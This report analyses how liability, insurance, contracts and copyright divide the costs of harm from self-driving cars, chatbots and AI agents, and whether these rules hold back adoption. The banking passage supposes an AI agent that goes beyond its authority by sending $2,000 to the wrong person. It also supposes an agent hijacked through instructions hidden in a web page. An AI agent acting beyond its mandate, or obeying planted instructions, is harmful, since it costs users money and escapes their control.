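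In the United States, the cyclist must usually prove that a company was negligent or that the car was defective. Proving a defect may require software experts and cost more than her claim is worth, so she depends on the company or its insurer to offer a fair settlement. State permit rules give her some assurance that the company can pay. California, for example, requires companies to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages before they test or deploy self-driving cars.

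In Germany, the holder of a vehicle, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes on the road, whether a person or a computer was driving. For automated driving, the law raises the limit on this liability from €5 million to €10 million for death and injury. An injured cyclist can claim directly from the holder's compulsory insurer without showing why the car braked late. The insurer can then try to recover its money from the manufacturer, which the EU's new product liability directive may make easier. A 2021 law allows Level 4 cars in approved areas if a human supervisor can switch them off remotely.

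Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has a similar effect. If an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer must compensate the cyclist and can then seek to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat, whereas German strict liability does not cover a person operating the vehicle. A British insurer may refuse to pay an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

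Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable to the government for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for a dangerous manoeuvre the car makes while driving itself. The company and its senior managers can be prosecuted for withholding safety information from regulators, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

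A system in which the insurer pays first and argues about liability later suits the cyclist much better than the American approach. However, an insurer may decide that suing a manufacturer over 80,000 euros isn't worthwhile and recover the money through everyone's premiums instead, which gives the manufacturer less reason to fix the brakes. An insurer with a thousand similar claims would have the evidence and the motive to sue.

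Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic, in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States. The company said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while it was on, unless the driver ignored a request to take over. It could make this promise partly because the system at first worked only below about 40 miles per hour, on suitable roads and in good weather. In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, reportedly because of high costs and weak demand. The limits that made the promise affordable probably also made the product less attractive.

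### A ticket for a car without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after watching it make an illegal U-turn. They couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver to name on it.

A California law, AB 1777, has filled part of this gap since 1 July 2026. Police can send a manufacturer a notice that its car broke a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, normally within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the department can act on a pattern of notices, including by restricting or suspending a permit. The traffic violation itself may also help an injured person's case, since breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence in California.

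Texas instead treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law. Congress may replace some of these state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would require developers to document why their cars are safe and would restrict states' power to regulate how the cars perform. It would also let a manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year, up from 2,500, that don't meet standards written for human drivers, such as those requiring a steering wheel. A Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would confine automated cars to the roads and conditions they were designed for. Neither appears to have become law, and both will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't act.

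The House bill would not necessarily end injury suits. Under current federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not excuse a manufacturer from ordinary liability. But the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a woman could not sue over a missing airbag, because her claim conflicted with a federal decision to let carmakers choose among safety devices. A federal rule that deliberately let developers choose between kinds of sensor might also bar suits over that choice.

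### What insurance claims show about Waymo

Researchers can use insurance claims from crashes to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. In a study published in December 2024, Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re and colleagues, some of whom worked for Waymo, counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used Swiss Re data covering more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving to calculate how many claims human drivers would have generated over the same distance.

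| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

The reductions were nearly as large against recent car models, many of which have features such as automatic braking, with 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. There were only two injury claims, however, so by a standard statistical calculation the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from roughly 70 to 99 per cent.

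Both companies have an interest in the result, since Waymo sells rides and Swiss Re sells insurance. Liability claims also leave out many crashes in which nobody blamed Waymo. But an insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, and people who have been hit have good reason to claim, so claims are better evidence than a developer's count of its own mistakes.

Waymo has also published its own comparison of crash reports, covering 127 million miles by September 2025. It found 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Even 127 million miles is too few to draw firm conclusions about deaths. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet no safer than average would be expected to have about 1.5 deaths over that distance, with roughly a one in five chance of none. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the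 RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was as safe as human drivers.

These results apply to Waymo's cars on the roads where they operate. They don't show that Tesla's systems, or Waymo's own in heavy snow, are equally safe.

### Safer than whom?

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before impact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation.

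The taxi did well compared with that imaginary driver. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed that courts make a similar comparison and hold the manufacturer responsible whenever the computer drives less carefully than a reasonable person would. An injured person could then prove her case in the usual way, for example by showing that the car ran a red light, without explaining the code. But the test would excuse the manufacturer for a crash that a human couldn't have avoided, even if the computer's faster reactions and better sensors would have allowed it to.

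A comparison with the best available system would be stricter. If a rival's taxi would have slowed to 10 miles per hour near a school at drop-off time, Waymo's choice of 17 looks less careful. But the rival may be slower everywhere, or may avoid difficult streets. This standard could also make a company whose cars were safer than any human driver liable for nearly every crash, because one competitor's cars were even safer.

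In product liability cases, courts consider whether the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted a safer design. The plaintiffs in Tesla's case pointed to features that existed separately, which shows that the safer design doesn't have to exist as a complete rival product. The case also shows the danger of hindsight, because after any crash an expert can name a feature that might have prevented it.

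Regulators and courts can reasonably use different comparisons. A regulator deciding whether to allow a fleet should compare it with human drivers, since keeping a safer fleet off the roads would lead to more deaths. Kalra and her colleague David Groves estimated in 2017 that allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The British Act requires cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers.

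A court deciding on compensation should focus on the failure that caused the injury. A low crash rate shouldn't excuse a known flaw, just as an excellent record doesn't protect a surgeon from liability for a careless operation. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they had sometimes driven past stopped school buses. If one of those cars had hit a child after the company knew about the problem, the fleet's safety record would have been a poor defence.

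### Why chatbot injuries are harder to judge

A crash happens at a known time and place, and the damage is usually obvious. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report serious crashes involving Level 2 and more advanced systems. Almost every state requires drivers to have insurance, so insurers know how often people crash per mile.

Chatbot companies have conversation logs, but these don't show what happens after the user closes the app. A company may never learn that a user followed its chatbot's advice about warfarin and ended up in hospital. There is also no good equivalent of miles driven, because a thousand conversations about recipes carry less risk than one about suicide. Nobody has a reliable figure for how the same users would have fared if they had talked to a friend, searched the web or done nothing. Neither developers nor their critics can therefore easily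 prove whether a chatbot is safer than the alternative.

Causation also differs, because software controls the steering and brakes when a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, whereas the user or an attacker has usually made the last decision when a chatbot contributes to a death. McGee's crash falls between these cases, since the jury had to decide how far a machine had influenced a person's carelessness. Megan Garcia and the Raines would have faced a similar question before a jury, but experts agree much less about how chatbots influence users.

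Even for cars, recorded evidence is useful only if others can get it. Cruise and Tesla each held the best account of their crashes, and regulators or plaintiffs learned important parts of it late. A family suing over a chatbot also depends on the developer's records, unless the conversations are still on the user's device. Regulators also have less power over chatbots. California could stop Cruise's driverless cars by suspending its permits, but chatbot companies generally don't need permits.

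### Who owns the driving data?

Copyright has played almost no part in these disputes. Waymo and Tesla train their systems largely on video and sensor readings that their own cars collect, so they usually have no author or publisher to ask for permission. No American court appears to have decided an infringement claim over training a self-driving car on road footage. US copyright doesn't protect facts, such as the distance to a kerb, and it lets anyone photograph a building that is visible from a public place. A camera may also capture a mural or an advertisement, but a claim based on a brief background appearance would be weak.

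Self-driving car companies have fought over trade secrets. In 2017, Waymo accused Uber of using trade secrets from about 14,000 files that a former Waymo engineer had taken. Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million.

This difference from chatbots may shrink. In 2024, Waymo researchers described an experimental driving system built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which had learned from text and images on the web. If such a model is used in a self-driving taxi, a copyright owner could challenge its original training on the same grounds as an author suing over a chatbot. The developer would have a strong argument that the taxi doesn't harm the market for the owner's work, because a ride is not a substitute for a book.

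## How do contracts, insurance and licences shift these risks?

Contracts, insurance and licences shift copyright risk much further than the risk of injury. The largest developers promise to defend paying business customers against copyright claims, and they buy licences from some publishers. The developers make no such promise for false accusations or injuries, and their terms of use leave most of those losses with the customer. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude such losses.

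### Copyright promises to customers

Microsoft began offering an indemnity to customers of its Copilot assistants in 2023. It then extended the indemnity to Azure OpenAI, a service businesses use to build their own products, and promised to "pay for any adverse judgments" over copyright in the outputs. By the end of that year, Google, Adobe, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had made similar promises, though generally not to users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

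The table compares the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* is the source for Microsoft's trademark exclusion.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Paying Copilot customers and Azure OpenAI customers | API and Enterprise customers | Paying business customers |
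| What the customer must do | On Azure, instruct the model not to infringe, test for copying and keep filters on | Use OpenAI's citation, filtering and safety features | Follow the contract and usage policy |
| Main exclusions | Trademark claims | Trademark claims, known infringement, modified or combined outputs, beta features | Trademark and patent claims, known infringement, the customer's own inputs, changes or combinations |

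Microsoft's conditions are the most detailed. An Azure customer must test its product for copied material, fix any significant continuing problem and keep a report to show Microsoft if somebody sues. A product that writes text must use a filter to block passages flagged as protected. Customers who let the filter run after the user has seen the answer lose protection for any text it then flags. Image generators must meet the general instruction and testing requirements but don't need a filter, although the film studios are suing over images.

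Small differences in an indemnity's wording could decide who pays. Suppose a chatbot reproduces two pages of a textbook, and the customer deletes one sentence and publishes the rest. Anthropic's indemnity excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's changes, so it should still cover the copied pages. OpenAI's indemnity "does not apply where" the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's product. Read literally, that clause would exclude the whole claim, along with much ordinary business use. The customer would have to persuade a court that it refers only to changes that caused the infringement.

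Anthropic also covers claims about the data it trained on, as Google has since 2023. This cover costs the developers little, because copyright owners have nearly always sued developers, rather than their customers, over training. Smaller suppliers tend to offer less. March 2025 figures from the contract-data firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, collected on stateofai.pages.dev, show that 33 per cent of AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims and 88 per cent capped their own liability.

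### Terms of use

A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. Anthropic's business customers can recover at most the fees they paid in the previous twelve months, even for negligence or a defective product, and nothing for lost profits. The cap doesn't apply to the copyright indemnity. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* set a flat $1,000 cap for shops that list their goods with OpenAI.

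Providers also use disclaimers to limit their liability. Anthropic provides outputs "as is", leaves the customer to decide whether a human should review them, and requires the customer to warn its own users that factual statements may be false. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but it also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose terms require clinicians to verify the information and use their own judgement. A plaintiff would cite that product as evidence that OpenAI expected medical use despite its general disclaimer.

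These clauses don't bind people who never agreed to them, so a cardiologist whom a chatbot falsely accuses can sue as if the terms didn't exist. Even a user who did agree may not be bound. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a charitable hospital had made a patient sign away any negligence claim before it would admit him. California's supreme court refused to enforce the release because the hospital provided an essential public service and the patient was in no position to bargain. The precedent helps a health chatbot's user only partly, because the chatbot is less essential than a hospital bed and the user can close the app. In Europe, the user would have a simpler argument, since the new product liability directive makes such clauses ineffective against an injured person.

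### When an AI agent sends the wrong amount

Suppose Maria lets an outside AI agent log in to her bank account and asks it to send her sister $200. It sends $2,000 to somebody else.

JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in March, makes the customer responsible if an AI agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's and accepts no duty to check them. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (2026) reports that in October the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it was blocking outside agents from customer accounts. Wells Fargo adopted similar terms from 24 November, and Citibank also revised its terms to treat an agent's transactions as approved by the customer, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired. Albu's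 *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who should be liable for the payments they authorise.

The developer may not pay either. In the terms for its agents, called dots, OpenAI makes users responsible for transactions made on their behalf and tells them to monitor their accounts. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, has argued that developers should bear the cost of such accidents.

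A bank's contract can't waive the protection consumers have under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E. These rules limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer, often to $50 if she reports a stolen card promptly. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may therefore end up "underwriting the risk" of AI agents' mistakes. But the Consumer Bankers Association argues that the limit may not apply, because a consumer who gives someone else her card or password can be liable for payments she didn't intend them to make.

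The bankers probably have the better argument about Maria's $2,000. If the agent counts as a person, she gave it access. If it is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's case against Perplexity, she made the transfer herself. Her position would be much stronger if a criminal had hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in a web page, since she never gave the criminal access.

### Why insurers fear a shared model

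Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a $1 million loss with a chatbot. An insurer covering all of them should expect about 100 claims a year. If the failures are unrelated, there will be more than 125 claims in fewer than one year in a hundred, so charging each business $12,500, or $125 million in total, will nearly always cover the losses.

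If all 10,000 chatbots ran on one model and a single bad update made them fail together, the average cost would be the same, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year, which equals eighty years of premiums. Real failures would fall between these extremes, because the same flaw wouldn't harm every business. Bad advice about medicines, for example, wouldn't affect a travel agent. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once.

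Many older liability policies don't mention AI and may therefore cover it by default. In January 2026 ISO, the organisation that writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) gives their scope:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
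- CG 40 48 removes only the last of these.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

Insurance Journal found no reliable figures in July on how many insurers were using ISO's AI exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know the number. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption, though she thought some insurers would prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. The law firm Fenwick warns that revised wording at renewal may reduce a business's cover without the business noticing.

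W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes further than this, applying to policies for company directors and for professional errors. It excludes even claims over a failure to notice that someone else's work came from an AI system. If a lawyer signed a colleague's brief without spotting its AI-invented citations, her malpractice policy might not cover the mistake.

Courts may read these exclusions narrowly. Jones Day (2026), which advises policyholders, notes that judges have traditionally done so, in favour of cover. Suppose a restaurant has a chatbot rewrite its menu, the new version omits a peanut warning, and a diner has a severe reaction. The insurer would argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the restaurant would blame a manager's failure to check the menu. McMullin knew of no leading case on the new exclusions.

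Fenwick compares this with cyberattacks, which older policies also covered by default until insurers excluded them and sold separate cyber policies. Separate AI policies already exist. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for claims by people harmed by a faulty AI tool. Its policy pays if the tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 85 per cent.

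Large developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure.

### What licences cost

A licence removes the risk of a suit from one owner, for the uses it names and for as long as it lasts. Most prices are secret. These are among the larger ones that companies have disclosed or news organisations have reported:

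| Licensor and developer | Material | Price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Current and archived news | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | Older non-fiction books, for three years | $5,000 per book, half of it for the author |
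| Shutterstock and several developers, 2023 | Images, video and music | $104 million in one year |

In music, Universal settled its suit against the song generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service. Warner made similar agreements with Udio and Suno the next month. None of the companies published a price.

The HarperCollins price is higher than the $3,109 per work in Anthropic's settlement. At $5,000 each, licensing the 4 million books that Google's researchers used in 2022 would cost $20 billion for three years. An obscure book would surely fetch less, but somebody would still have to find its owner. HarperCollins asked its authors to opt in, because a publisher can't license rights that it doesn't hold. (Courts disagree about whether such prices count as market harm in a fair use case.)

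Collective licences avoid millions of separate negotiations. In 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing organisation, added AI uses to the annual licence it sells to businesses, but only for internal use. A company can use journal articles in its staff's chatbot under that licence but can't train a public one. Sweden's music society STIM went further in September 2025 with a licence that lets developers train on its members' songs in return for fees and a share of revenue. Copyright owners can stay out of both schemes, so a developer still needs separate permission to use their works.

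### Models trained only on permitted works

A developer can also train only on material it has permission to use. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, mainly on its own stock library and on openly licensed and public-domain images, and it indemnifies some business customers for Firefly's output. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 per cent of the training images were AI-generated, including some made by Midjourney, which the studios are now suing.

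The best public evidence on training models with permitted text comes from *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues. They collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain writing and used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power on unlicensed text. The new models did well on tests of knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because government documents and scientific papers contain little of it. But Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, and newer models of similar size that were trained on far more text scored much higher. The experiment shows that permitted text can produce a useful model, but it doesn't show that there is enough of it to train a leading one.

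Image generators seem to need less data. In 2023, Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained one on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, and human judges rated it about equal to Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a far larger collection. Most of the pictures lacked captions, so the researchers generated captions with another model, which had been trained on ordinary web data.

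Even a licensed model can memorise an article, and the licence may not let it reproduce one for the public.

### Who pays when the health chatbot fails?

Suppose the health-advice company stops training its own model and builds its chatbot on Anthropic's for $200,000 a year. Its general liability policy contains CG 40 47, the broadest of the three exclusions.

| Loss | Anthropic's indemnity | Liability policy | Who probably pays |
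|---|---|---|---|
| The warfarin user's $150,000 hospital bill | No | Excluded | The company, if negligent or if the chatbot was a defective product |
| A false claim that a cardiologist lost her licence | No | Excluded | The company, if at fault |
| Two textbook pages that the model had memorised | Yes | No | Anthropic |
| Two pages from a textbook the company uploaded | No | No | The company |
| A $900 scan after a false cancer warning | No | No | The user, because the loss is purely financial |

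The company could try to recover the hospital bill from Anthropic, but it agreed to evaluate the outputs itself and accepted them without any warranty of accuracy. If the same flaw put ten users in hospital, at a cost of $1.5 million, the cap would limit its recovery to $200,000. If it had broken Anthropic's usage policy, it might also have to pay for Anthropic's defence. The injured user is not a party to that contract and could sue Anthropic directly, which matters if the company can't pay.

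A specialist AI policy might fill the gap, depending on what triggers payment. A policy that pays only for a decline in the chatbot's performance would not cover the warfarin user's claim if the chatbot missed 4 per cent of dangerous drug combinations when the insurer assessed it and still misses 4 per cent.

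## Do liability and copyright rules hold back deployment?

Liability and copyright rules have changed some AI products and helped to close at least one company, but nobody appears to have shown that they have slowed the spread of AI overall. The best evidence on liability comes from medical devices and small aircraft, and it is mixed. Several of the best-known delays to AI products had more to do with privacy or competition law than with liability or copyright. When liability keeps a product off the market, society may be better off without that product.

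### When staying out is the right decision

Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* gives the standard economic argument for liability. If damages equal the harm, a company bears the full cost of the injuries its product causes, so it has a reason to make the product safer. Viscusi argues that companies should keep adding safety until the next improvement would cost more than it is worth, even though some risk remains.

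The difficulty is that a liable company pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a company could sell a chatbot to one million users at a fixed price and make $10 profit on each, or $10 million a year. The chatbot would injure two people a year, at a cost of $10 million each. If the company had to pay for the injuries, it would lose $10 million, so it stays out. Whether that is good for society depends on how much users would have gained beyond what they paid:

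| Users' gain | Company's profit before damages | Total gain to users | Cost of injuries | Effect of the chatbot on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 each | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million | Gain of $20 million |
| $5 each | $10 million | $5 million | $20 million | Loss of $5 million |

The company stays out in both cases because its users' gains don't appear in its accounts. Staying out costs society $20 million in the top row and saves it $5 million in the bottom row.

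The fixed price matters a lot. If users would gain $30 each, the company could charge them $15 more, pay for both injuries and still make $5 million. Raising the price is harder if the chatbot is free, or if a rival doesn't have to pay for the injuries it causes.

The company might also make the chatbot safer. Suppose a filter costing $4 million a year would prevent both injuries. A liable company would buy it and earn $6 million. A company exempt from liability could earn $10 million without the filter, so its only reasons to buy one would be conscience or reputation.

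Copyright differs from liability because a licence fee transfers money from a developer to an author, while an injury is a loss no matter who pays for it. If a $15 million fee keeps the chatbot off the market, users go without it and the authors get nothing. But if developers never pay, fewer people may write the textbooks that later models need.

### Medical devices and small aircraft

A 1993 study by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Liability costs at the average level were associated with about 15 per cent more research spending relative to the size of the business, but at very high levels the association turned negative. Companies facing moderate liability may have been investing in safer designs, though it's also possible that companies with novel products paid more for insurance.

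Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case in which liability risk held back innovation. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of plastics and silicone then began to withdraw from the whole implant market. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices.

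Implant patenting by American firms fell even relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. That points to the supply of materials as the cause, rather than a general loss of patients' confidence in implants, which would also have discouraged inventors. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer injuries. Congress exempted most suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

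Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses might refuse to supply health start-ups if they brought in little revenue and much of the legal risk. The start-ups would often be too small to pay damages for a serious injury, so patients would sue the developer, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont. But implants were a tiny market for DuPont, whereas OpenAI already sells a version of ChatGPT to hospitals. There is little sign so far that large developers are leaving health care.

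Lawsuits against a product's maker seem to have narrower effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and new applications recovered soon after it ended. The company's other products were unaffected, and its patenting didn't slow. Devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

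These results are less reassuring for a chatbot company than for a device company. A device maker can delay a new hip joint and keep selling pacemakers, but a chatbot may be nearly all an AI start-up sells. Seven years is also a very long time in AI. However, OpenAI has kept releasing new models while defending lawsuits over an old one.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 reduced liability instead, by ending most product liability claims against the manufacturers of small aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old. According to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, American manufacturers shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978 but 928 in 1994. In 2000 they shipped 2,816.

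The experts GAO consulted rated the law the biggest reason for the recovery, but they also credited the strong economy and new schemes for sharing business aircraft. Shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, and the average price of a new piston aircraft rose 25 per cent after inflation between 1994 and 1999. Liability had evidently hurt the industry, but so had recessions, high running costs and declining interest in flying.

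The law also affected how people flew. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) compared aircraft over 18 years old with similar younger ones. Manufacturers had settled the designs years earlier, so any change in accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots. Once owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer, they flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent, largely because people changed how much and what kind of flying they did, according to the published version as quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

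This is an argument against making developers liable for all harm, since a lawyer who can't shift liability to the developer has more reason to check a chatbot's citations. The argument is much weaker when the user is a suicidal teenager, or when the victim is a pedestrian who never chose to use the system. The study also can't show whether manufacturers would have designed less safe aircraft if they had expected less liability from the start.

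### Products that companies delayed or restricted

No study appears to have measured how liability or copyright affects the release of AI products. The available evidence is a set of individual cases, and companies' explanations for them:

| Product | What happened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard in the EU | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after its US launch | Privacy |
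| Meta's AI assistant in the EU | Postponed in June 2024, then launched with fewer features in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its US launch | Competition law |
| Song downloads from Udio | Ended in October 2025 | Copyright settlement with Universal |
| Open-ended chats for under-18s on Character.AI | Ended in November 2025 | Safety of minors, after lawsuits and questions from regulators |

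The four European delays had little to do with liability or copyright, so relaxing those rules would probably not have brought any of the products to Europe sooner. Meta postponed its assistant after the Irish privacy regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed its delay on an EU law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. Similarly, a safety regulator suspended Cruise's driverless cars in California.

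A company may have reasons for delaying a product beyond the one it gives. Apple blamed its delay on a competition law that it opposed, and a delay puts pressure on legislators because voters notice when their phones lack a feature. The delay may also give engineers more time to finish the product.

Copyright has had clearer effects on what users can do with a product than on where companies sell it. Udio's users could still generate songs but could no longer take them off the platform. In October 2025, days after launching a video app based on its Sora model, OpenAI promised copyright owners more control over the use of their characters. Copyright may also have kept one product out of a country. Google extended AI Mode, a chatbot-style form of search, to much of Europe that month but left out France, and press reports linked the decision to a long dispute over paying French publishers.

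The restrictions that followed injury suits have mostly applied to minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Regulators and bad publicity were pushing both companies in the same direction, so it's hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. If the chats were harming some teenagers as badly as the families allege, the restrictions are what liability is supposed to achieve. But lonely teenagers who benefited from the chats have lost that benefit and can't sue over it.

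### What stops businesses from using AI?

Business surveys give a broader picture, though they cover potential users of AI rather than the developers that might withhold it. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that have considered AI why they don't use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce, explains the 2025 results. *AI Adoption Research*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), reports on interviews with 3,500 businesses. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's figures come from a US Census Bureau survey.

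| Survey | Who answered | Most common reason | Nearest reason to legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms that considered AI but don't use it | Lack of expertise, 70% | Unclear legal consequences, 54% |
| DSIT, early 2025 | UK firms, including some that use AI | No identified use for it, 71% | Unclear regulation, 28% |
| North Carolina, winter 2025–26 | Firms with no plans to use AI | Not applicable to the business, 63% | Privacy or security, about 22% |

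The Eurostat figure of 54 per cent covers only firms that had considered AI without adopting it. These were 11.1 per cent of all the firms surveyed, so those that cited unclear legal consequences make up about 6 per cent of the total. Most firms that don't use AI had not considered adopting it, let alone its legal consequences.

In the DSIT survey, 43 per cent of firms planning to use AI cited unclear regulation, against 28 per cent of firms overall. Of all the firms that cited it, 72 per cent called it a significant obstacle. Firms that see no use for AI have no reason to consider its legal risks, so legal risk probably matters more than its rank in these lists suggests.

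None of the answers isolates liability or copyright. "Legal consequences" might mean an injury suit, a copyright claim or a fine under the AI Act, and many respondents probably had no particular law in mind. Results also vary with the question. DIGIT reports a YouGov survey of small British firms in which 42 per cent said legal risks put them off investing more in AI. Yet the ONS, Britain's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 41 per cent of firms with ten or more employees had met no barriers in the previous three months, and that fewer firms mentioned regulation than mentioned expertise or cost.

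Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI adoption across 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported legal, ethical and privacy concerns, but this link weakened over the period, while the link with practical obstacles, such as missing data or expertise, grew stronger. The study doesn't establish causation, because firms that start using AI may discover new problems or stop worrying about earlier ones.

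AI adoption has grown quickly. In the EU, the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, though part of the increase in the final year came from a wider definition of AI. In the UK, the share of firms using AI rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to 35 per cent in June 2026, according to the ONS. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of US firms were using AI around the start of 2026, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight.

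AI adoption has grown fast even though hardly any of the law is settled. This rules out the strongest version of the complaint, that companies can't deploy AI until the law is settled. But adoption might have grown even faster without the legal risk.

### Copyright and investment

Copyright rules on training may affect where companies build models more than where people use them. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, published an estimate that Britain would attract £3.2 billion a year of AI investment involving text and data mining if it had a copyright exception for commercial mining, and £1.4 billion to £2.4 billion without one. The association commissioned the study and favours the exception. The estimate also assumes that developers in the United States already have such protection, but whether they do is still unsettled.

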